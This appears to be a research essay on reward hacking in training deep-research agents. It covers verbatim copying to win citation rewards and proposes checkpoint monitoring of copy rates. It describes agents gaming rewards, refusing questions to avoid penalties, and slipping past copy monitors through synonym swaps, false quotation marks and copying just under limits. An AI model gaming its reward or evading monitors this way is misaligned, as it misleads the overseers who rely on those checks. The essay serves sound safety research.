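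They also tested what the citation reward contributed by training the same model from step 650 to step 1,300, once with the reward and once without it. The average over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without. On the benchmark of scientific questions that includes citation scores, the two versions scored 86.4 and 86.7. The rubric was apparently enough to keep citations accurate for those 650 steps, but both versions had already been trained with the citation reward, and the main run shows that the effect didn't last indefinitely.

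From the start to the end of reinforcement learning, citation precision on that benchmark rose from 65.3 to 90.5 percent and recall from 51.6 to 71.6 percent. The reports' coverage of the points in the benchmark's rubric also rose, from 81.4 to 92.4 percent, so the agent did more than write safer sentences. More copying could still account for part of the gain in precision, and measuring that part would require a control curve. The later drop in citation performance is just as ambiguous, since either more rewording or more careless citation would cause one.

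### Near copies in published examples

The paper prints some of the agent's texts alongside the snippets it found, so a few fragments can be counted by hand. One text comes from the supervised stage, when the model learned from reports by GPT-5. A cited passage of 40 words about artificial intelligence in education consists entirely of two runs from its snippet, 12 and 28 words long. GPT-5 dropped only an abbreviation in parentheses and the dates at the end. The passage has a coverage of 1.0 and a density of 23.2.

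GPT-5 was instructed to synthesize findings rather than list them, and the text outside the citation tags does use new wording. The text inside the tags then repeats the same point in almost the words of the source. Shao and colleagues filtered these training examples for correct format and, for short questions, also for correct answers, but neither filter removes copying.

A report by the finished agent, on how companies report their social responsibility, follows the same pattern. One of its snippets states that the choice between a narrow and a broad approach depends on views about the intended scope and audience. The agent cites this snippet several times:

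| Cited text in the report | What the snippet supports |
|---|---|
| The snippet's own sentence with a few words removed | All of it |
| A narrow approach is linked to a narrower audience | That approach and audience are related, but not how |
| A broad approach targets a broader audience | The same |

The near copy has 19 words in fragments of 6, 2, 2 and 9 words. Its coverage is 1.0, or 0.79 with a five-word minimum, and its density is 6.6. The two reworded claims are plausible but go beyond the snippet. A strict judge would give only the copy full marks for recall, so the difference between $a$ and $b$ that pushes a model toward copying appears even in this one report.

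Here too, a sentence can copy from its source and still make a claim the source doesn't support. Another cited sentence copies eleven consecutive words from a snippet about involving stakeholders, then adds that the purpose is to decide what to report. The snippet breaks off before any such purpose appears.

The researchers picked these individual examples for display, so they can't be used to calculate a copy rate. They do suggest that some of the agent's copying came from its supervised training. Reinforcement learning may have increased the copying, reduced it or left it unchanged. The data and model weights are public, so anyone could check by comparing how much the model copies before and after reinforcement learning when given the same questions and pages.

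A version of this agent that skipped the supervised stage reached the highest training reward but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect that different starting models exploit a reward in different ways.

### Criteria that penalize copying

Shao and colleagues propose countering verbatim copying with a negative criterion in the rubric. At each training step, a language model reads the eight reports on a question and the searches behind them, then proposes new criteria. The system then drops every criterion that gives all eight reports the same mark and keeps up to five of the rest, choosing those whose marks vary most.

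This should work best while copying is still uneven, because the method can't correct a habit that every report shares equally. If three of the eight reports copy heavily, a criterion against copying lowers their scores relative to the other five. If all eight copy equally, they all get the same mark and the system drops the criterion. Keeping it wouldn't help, since subtracting the same amount from every report doesn't change which ones are above average.

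A more basic problem with applying the criterion is that the judge that scores the reports can't compare them with their sources. The model that writes the criteria is given the retrieved text, but the judge's prompt contains only the question, the report and the criterion. Unless the criterion quotes the copied passage, the judge has to guess from the style whether text was copied. A cheaper version of the training used the small model Qwen3-8B both to write the criteria and to score the reports. When writing the criteria, it was given only the final reports, so it couldn't identify copying at that stage either.

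Shao and colleagues plot an example of a different fault, irrelevant code. They trained a model on a single task, writing a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (giving a language model retrieved documents to work from). The initial rubric's only criterion was that the survey should mention the first paper on the subject. Some answers turned into Python programs. After new criteria penalized the code, it became less common than in a run with an unchanged rubric.

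The experiment shows that negative criteria can suppress a fault the judge can see in the answer itself, such as code. No one has tested whether they can suppress copying, which a judge can detect only by comparing the answer with its source.

### Other rewards for using evidence

Some developers worry about agents that ignore their sources. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe agents that run searches to satisfy the reward and then answer without using the results. They trained a model on short factual questions and rewarded answers that the cited evidence supported. As the model's answers improved, the reward gave less weight to support and more to correctness. Without the support reward, training became unstable and often collapsed, so removing such rewards to prevent copying could destabilize training.

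Another part of their reward tests whether the model depends on its evidence. The program replaces the documents that the model cited with unrelated text and checks whether the model becomes less confident that they are helpful. This penalizes a model that ignores what it finds, but it would not penalize one that copies, because a copying model depends completely on its evidence.

A support reward can also be used to improve an agent's instructions without changing the model's weights. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) had a second model rewrite the instructions. Only correct answers earned a reward, and its size depended on whether the links worked, whether the pages were relevant and supported the claims, and whether the citations were properly numbered. On 200 tasks about new topics, the score for factual support rose from 0.527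 to 0.622.

The new instructions required the agent to put the answer first, attach one claim to each citation, check that the page's main content supports the claim, and cite only pages in the collection. These rules don't require copying, and they show that a support reward can also lead to more careful checking. The rule about one claim per citation could discourage synthesis, because it splits up sentences that combine several sources. The scores ignore wording, so they can't show whether the reports' wording became more like that of the pages they cite.

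An advantage of instructions is that people can read them. Lumer and colleagues found that nearly half of the best prompt was a list of training questions with their answers. The list, which the second model had copied in, didn't improve the reward. An instruction to copy sentences from the sources would have been just as easy to spot. After reinforcement learning, the same habit would be in the model's weights, and people could detect it only by examining the model's reports.

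## How to monitor copy rates during training

Measuring copy rates at regular checkpoints (saved versions of the model) can show when copying began and what else changed with it, while a developer can still stop the run or change the reward. A measurement taken only after training can show just that the agent copies. No study seems to have published copy rates for a deep research agent over the course of its training. Pham and colleagues tracked them for short answers written from given passages, and other researchers have tracked judges' scores. The protocol here combines these practices with some untested proposals.

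### Prompts and stored sources

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested its models on the same 300 held-out prompts per subject every 25 training steps. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested its models every 20 steps, using questions from a different benchmark than the training questions. Lumer and colleagues grouped their questions by source article and never used the same article for both optimization and testing.

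A developer could choose 200 prompts for a research agent in the same way, and keep a second set for after the run. The second set is necessary because choosing the checkpoint with the best score favors scores that are high by chance. When Lumer and colleagues selected their best instructions on 24 tasks, the reward seemed to rise by 0.202, but on 500 unseen tasks it rose by 0.079.

Live search makes checkpoints hard to compare, because a later checkpoint may find different pages. Every checkpoint can instead write its 200 reports from the same stored pages, so that only the writing can change. For a smaller set of prompts, perhaps 50, the agent should also search freely, and every text it retrieves should be saved. This two-part arrangement is a proposal, although Lumer and colleagues' agent searched a frozen collection of documents. The source pool, the exclusions and the matching program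 should stay the same for the whole run.

### What to record at each checkpoint

| Record | What it can reveal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage with a five-word minimum, and the share of copied sentences | More or less copying | Pham and colleagues tracked copied words during training |
| Density and novel 5-grams | Longer or shorter copied runs | Established metrics, but tracking them in training is a proposal |
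| Median, 95th percentile and maximum of each report's longest match | A few reports with whole copied paragraphs | Proposal |
| Share of near-copied sentences | Light rewording | Pham and colleagues counted near copies in trained models, but the definition below is a proposal |
| Share of words in quotation marks, and share of quotations that match a source | More quotation, or false quotation | Proposal |
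| Report length, refusals and empty sentences | An agent that avoids errors by writing less | Pham and colleagues |
| Citation precision and recall, with precision split between copied and reworded sentences | Better support that comes only from copying | Pham and colleagues measured errors in reworded sentences separately |
| Quality score from a judge not used in training | Gains that exist only for the training judge | Yang and colleagues; Mahmoud and colleagues |

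A sentence is empty if a checker accepts it based on the question alone. Pham and colleagues give the example of answering a question about a song with "The song was released."

A sentence could count as near-copied if at least 60 percent of its words appear in the same order in a single source sentence, but fewer than half are in copied fragments of five or more words. The reworded sentence about closing hospitals (80 percent) and the close paraphrase about the Harrow Street bridge (65 percent) would count, but the unrelated sentence about cold fans in a stadium (46 percent) would not. These examples are invented, so the cutoff needs testing on real sentences first.

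The highest copy rates need to be tracked separately from the average, because one report with a copied page barely changes an average over 200 reports. *Project Alexandria* gives the overlap for the top 5 percent of its texts to check whether a low average hides copying. With 200 reports, the 95th percentile depends on only about ten of them, so reading those ten is more useful than analyzing small changes in the percentile.

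The second judge can be a more expensive model, because it scores far fewer reports than the training judge. Yang and colleagues' second judge cost 20 times as much as their training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues used three models from different companies.

The second judge should also rate each report as a whole, without the rubric, because even a better judge can miss a drop in quality when it uses the same rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

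Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and a program compares how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four of their main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. The signal doesn't detect copying, but it could indicate when to run a full evaluation.

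Copy rates take almost no compute to calculate, so a program can also calculate them for the reports that training already produces. Shao and colleagues generated 256 reports at every step, eight on each of 32 questions. These rates are noisier because the questions change from step to step, but a sudden rise would be visible before the next checkpoint.

### Reading the curves together

Pham and colleagues' results for one nine-billion-parameter model show why a copy rate should be read alongside other measurements. Every version in this table except the original was trained with a reward for supported sentences. Exact match tests whether an answer contains the expected facts.

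| Version | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Support reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6 |
| With a penalty for moving away from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With a penalty for copied words | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

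The reward rose in every version, but each one got worse at giving the expected facts. The fourth version declined to answer most questions, yet it looks like a success by copy rate alone. By the same measure, the third version looks unchanged.

For research agents, four patterns deserve particular attention. The values here are invented.

| | Start | Precision and copying rise | Copying rises, quality falls | Light rewording | Longer reports |
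|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied sentences | 20% | 40% | 40% | 8% | 20% |
| Near-copied sentences | 5% | 4% | 4% | 22% | 5% |
| Citation precision | 70% | 77% | 77% | 70% | 70% |
| Precision, reworded sentences only | 63% | 63% | 63% | 68% | 63% |
| Report length (words) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Second judge (out of 10) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |

If precision and copying rise together while precision among the reworded sentences stays the same, as it does here, copying accounts for the whole gain in precision. Such a gain may be acceptable if the second judge's score does not fall and the report marks its quotations.

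When copying rises and quality falls, the run has probably gone on too long. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, the second judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72 percent. They don't interpret the size of the gap, because one judge may be stricter, but a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. That could happen if a judge's errors change as the model's writing changes, so someone should read examples from before and after the peak. If quality begins to fall well before copying rises, something else is wrong, such as the uniform, template-like answers that Yang and colleagues found late in training.

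Light rewording looks like progress on most of the usual metrics, as it did for the sentence about closing hospitals. Here even the precision of reworded sentences rises from 63 to 68 percent, only because near copies now count as reworded and are easier to get right than free paraphrases. The problem is visible in the share of near-copied sentences, which rises from 5 to 22 percent.

If the copy rate stays flat while reports get longer, readers get more copied text. At a 20 percent copy rate, a report that grows from 2,000 to 3,000 words goes from 400 copied words to 600, assuming sentences have the same average length. A flat rate can also hide a change within the report. If the extra 1,000 words are general remarks without any copying, the other 2,000 words must contain all 600 copied words, so their copy rate has risen from 20 to 30 percent. Calculating the rate separately for cited sentences,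 or for each part of the report, would show this. Greater length is itself a warning sign, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that longer answers with more claims tended to get lower overall ratings from judges without a rubric.

### A control curve for checkpoints

To adapt the control curve to checkpoints, a developer can prompt the starting agent to copy to different degrees, instead of training separate models as Ladhak and colleagues did. This version is a proposal:

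1. Give the starting checkpoint four different instructions, from writing entirely in its own words to copying sentences wherever possible.
2. Have it write reports on the 200 test prompts under each instruction, from the same stored pages.
3. Plot citation precision against the share of copied sentences, and connect the four points.
4. Add each later checkpoint to the graph, using its normal instructions, and record its distance above or below the curve.

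Suppose the starting agent has a precision of 66, 70, 77 and 83 percent when it copies 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent of its sentences. With its normal instructions it copies 20 percent. Training then gives these results:

| Training step | Copied sentences | Precision | Curve at that copy rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30% | 76% | 73.5% | +2.5 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 82% | 80% | +2 |
| 1,500 | 60% | 83% | 83% | 0 |

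Precision rises throughout training, but the gain beyond copying is largest at step 500 and is gone by step 1,500. A developer who looked only at precision would keep the last checkpoint, even though the starting agent could have matched it with a different prompt.

An instruction to copy may also change which claims the agent chooses, so the curve is only an approximation, and it doesn't cover copy rates outside its range. People should also check some of the judgments at both ends of the curve, because three automatic checkers that Ladhak and colleagues tested gave higher scores to more extractive summaries.

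Pham and colleagues used an alternative that doesn't require a curve. They measured the error rate among reworded sentences and the number of supported reworded sentences per answer. The second number is necessary because a model can lower its error rate by leaving out difficult claims. For example, with the penalty for moving away from the original model, the average error rate over five datasets fell from 4.7 to 3.9 percent, but supported reworded sentences also fell, from 2.17 to 2.03 per answer.

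### How large a change has to be

Because every checkpoint answers the same prompts, a program can subtract the starting checkpoint's copy rate from the later one's for each prompt and average the differences. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ the number of prompts, the 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = 1.96 \times \frac{0.10}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.014$$

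With these illustrative values, the developer's choice of prompts could explain a rise in the average copy rate from 0.20 to 0.21, but probably not a rise to 0.23. Pairing the prompts makes the margin smaller. If copy rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.15 at each checkpoint, treating the two sets of reports as unrelated would give a margin of 0.029.

Judges' scores can vary much more. Lumer and colleagues found an average gain of 0.079, which was 0.247 times the standard deviation of the differences, so that standard deviation must have been about 0.32. With 500 tasks, the margin of error is 0.028, consistent with their published interval of 0.051 to 0.107. With 200 tasks, it would have been 0.044.

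Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Over 20 checkpoints with no real change, about one comparison will fall outside a 95 percent margin. Widening the margin from 0.014 to about 0.021 keeps the chance of any false alarm across all 20 below 5 percent. An unusual set of reports from the starting checkpoint would affect every later comparison. Generating several reports per prompt at that checkpoint and averaging their copy rates would reduce this risk.

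These margins don't cover the randomness of training. When Lumer and colleagues repeated their optimization with three random seeds, the gains were 0.079, 0.130 and 0.112. A single run can show that this agent now copies more, but not that the reward will always have that effect.

### Why there is no universal threshold

The same model can have very different copy rates on different tasks. Before training, the model in Pham and colleagues' table copied 38.8 percent of its words on one dataset and an average of 28.1 percent across five. A 30 percent limit for all tasks would have flagged the model on the first dataset before training began, but not the version that copied 11.8 percent and refused most questions.

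Comparing a checkpoint with the starting model avoids much of this problem, since the subject, source pool and counting rules are the same. Pham and colleagues raise an alarm if the rate of copied words, empty sentences or refusals rises more than 3 percentage points above the starting model's, or if answers fall below 85 percent of the length of the starting model's answers. A developer can set similar limits before the run, as long as they are wider than the margin of error.

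The starting model may already copy too much, especially if it learned from reports that do, so human-written reports provide a useful second comparison. People who know the subject could write reports on about 30 of the prompts from the same stored pages, and the program would measure them the same way. If these writers copy 8 percent of their sentences and the agent starts at 35 percent, a flat curve during training means the agent still copies more than four times as often as they do. The human rate shows how much overlap comes from names and phrases that a careful writer would also keep, though it isn't a target.

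A short trial can test whether the alarms work. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges known biases to identify when a model began to exploit them. Similarly, a developer could add a small bonus for copied sentences to the reward and see how soon the change appears in the log.

### When the monitor becomes part of the reward

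A copy rate is most reliable while it has no effect on training. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) is about monitors that read a model's written reasoning and lower its reward when the text looks suspicious. It cites 2025 research in which such penalties could remove the visible evidence faster than the behavior itself. A copy detector examines the report directly, so the agent can't hide a copied run of words from it, but the agent can break up the run by changing a word here and there.

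*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares three ways to use a monitor. A penalty proportional to the monitor's score influences training most, followed by a fixed penalty above a threshold, then dropping flagged outputs from training. The paper concludes that a weak signal won't suppress the behavior, while a signal that dominates the reward may mainly teach the model to evade the monitor. The evidence is modest, since for monitors that read a model's internal activity, the ratio of the penalty to the rest of the reward had a correlation of only −0.24 with changes in that activity. Still, the ratio is easy to log, and the paper calculates it as the average penalty divided by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps.

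Developers who penalize one copy metric should therefore keep others out of the reward. If the penalty uses five-word fragments, near-copied sentences can serve as the independent check. The main responses to a rising copy rate have different weaknesses:

| Response | Likely evasion or failure | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Only watching | Copying continues | The copy rate itself |
| Penalty above a threshold | Synonym swaps, false quotation marks, refusals, or copying up to the limit | Near-copied sentences, quotations that match no source, refusals and length, and a cluster of reports just below the limit |
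| Negative criterion in the rubric | Copied text that reads like the agent's own | Coverage, which a program calculates from the sources |
| New citation reward | Dropped citations, too many citations, or empty sentences | Uncited claims, citations per claim, and the share of empty sentences |
| Supervised training first | Copying learned from the examples, or inaccurate rewording | Copy rate of the examples and the starting model, and precision among reworded sentences |

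Monitoring the copy rate without training on it is sensible when copying rises slightly and quality doesn't fall. The developer can still use the rate to pick an earlier checkpoint, which optimizes for the metric much less than thousands of training steps would.

A penalty above a threshold leaves room for names and necessary quotations. With a reward $R$, a copy rate $c$ and a limit $c_0$, the new reward would be

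$$R' = R - \lambda \max(0,\, c - c_0)$$

Pham and colleagues penalized all copied words and set $\lambda$ to the difference in support between copied and reworded sentences. With the earlier values of 98 and 70 percent, $\lambda$ would be 0.28. If the penalty applied only above a limit, copying would still raise the reward below that limit, so an agent that starts at 10 percent with a limit of 25 percent could drift up to 25 percent without any penalty.

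Pham and colleagues' results also show that a model can sometimes avoid a penalty more easily by refusing than by writing better. The effect depends on the model. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the same kind of penalty cut copying from 38.0 to 15.5 percent across five datasets, while refusals rose only from 4.7 to 7.0 percent. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) pairs a copy penalty with a second penalty for texts more than five words longer than a reference text. Reports have no such reference, but a developer could set a range of acceptable lengths.

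If the penalty ignores text in quotation marks, an agent can avoid it by putting quotation marks around everything it copies. Quoting exactly is at least honest, and monitoring would show a rising share of quoted words. Putting quotation marks around altered text is worse, but a program can detect this by searching the sources for each quotation.

Exact matching is also easy to defeat. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) described how memorized code from GitHub's Copilot got past a filter when the capitalization or spacing changed, or when the code contained small errors. Ignoring case and spacing solves part of the problem. To catch minor changes in wording, *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses a penalty that combines exact 3-gram and 4-gram matches with a score based on the longest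 common subsequence. The penalty stops a model from copying its final answer into its reasoning, but it could also be applied to copying from sources. If it were used that way in training, the same measure would no longer be an independent check for light rewording.

A negative criterion in the rubric can describe the kind of copying that matters, which a word count can't. The judge needs to see the matching source passages, or the agent may only learn to make copied text sound like its own. To make rubrics harder to exploit, Yang and colleagues left out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step. On science questions, the second judge gave their largest model about 57 percent late in training, compared with 50.4 percent when no criteria were left out. The score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the method. Nobody has tested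 the method on copying.

Changing the citation reward addresses the cause more directly. Pham and colleagues give credit only to sentences that the passages support and that are neither copied nor empty. They also compare each sentence with all the other sentences written for the same question. With their method, a copied sentence always gets the lowest credit, whereas in ordinary training it benefits whenever the rest of its answer scores well.

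For the nine-billion-parameter model, this reduced copied words from 28.1 to 22.2 percent across five datasets, while answers grew from 97 to 109 words and supported reworded sentences rose from 2.17 to 3.04 per answer. The model also didn't learn to copy just below the cutoff, since the share of its reworded sentences in that range fell from 11.3 to 9.2 percent. These were short answers from given passages, so the method would need a few changes for a research agent. For example, it gives no credit for marked quotations, so it could eliminate useful ones. It also made models less likely to decline questions that the passages couldn't answer.

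Agents can also exploit citation rewards. If the score covers only cited claims, an agent can raise it by dropping the citations it is least sure of. *DEEPRUBRIC* prevents this by asking a judge whether each uncited sentence needs a citation and giving sentences that do zero for recall. But its precision check accepts a citation when key points are "extracted from the snippet", so it doesn't discourage copying. An agent can also cite every page it found, so *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) subtracts points for irrelevant citations.

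Rewarding a model for sharing wording with its sources is risky, even when the aim is to make it use the right evidence. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) rewards reasoning that shares n-grams with relevant passages and penalizes overlap with irrelevant ones. When the penalty was too weak, the reward encouraged copying from relevant and irrelevant passages alike. A reward for connecting evidence seems better suited to reports. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes such a reward for search agents, which checks whether an agent's claims are supported and connected to each other. In reports, a similar reward could favor conclusions that need several sources, since a model can't reach these by copying a sentence.

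Starting with supervised training can make copying rarer before reinforcement learning begins, as it did in the 2019 experiments. Shao and colleagues found that training on even 5 percent of their example reports gave a better starting point than training on none, although they measured benchmark scores rather than copying. In a side experiment, they kept only the agent's own reports that scored above 0.6 for both citation precision and coverage of the rubric. A limit on unmarked copying would be simple to add to such a filter, but it should apply together with the precision requirement, because the 2019 models that copied less also made more false statements.
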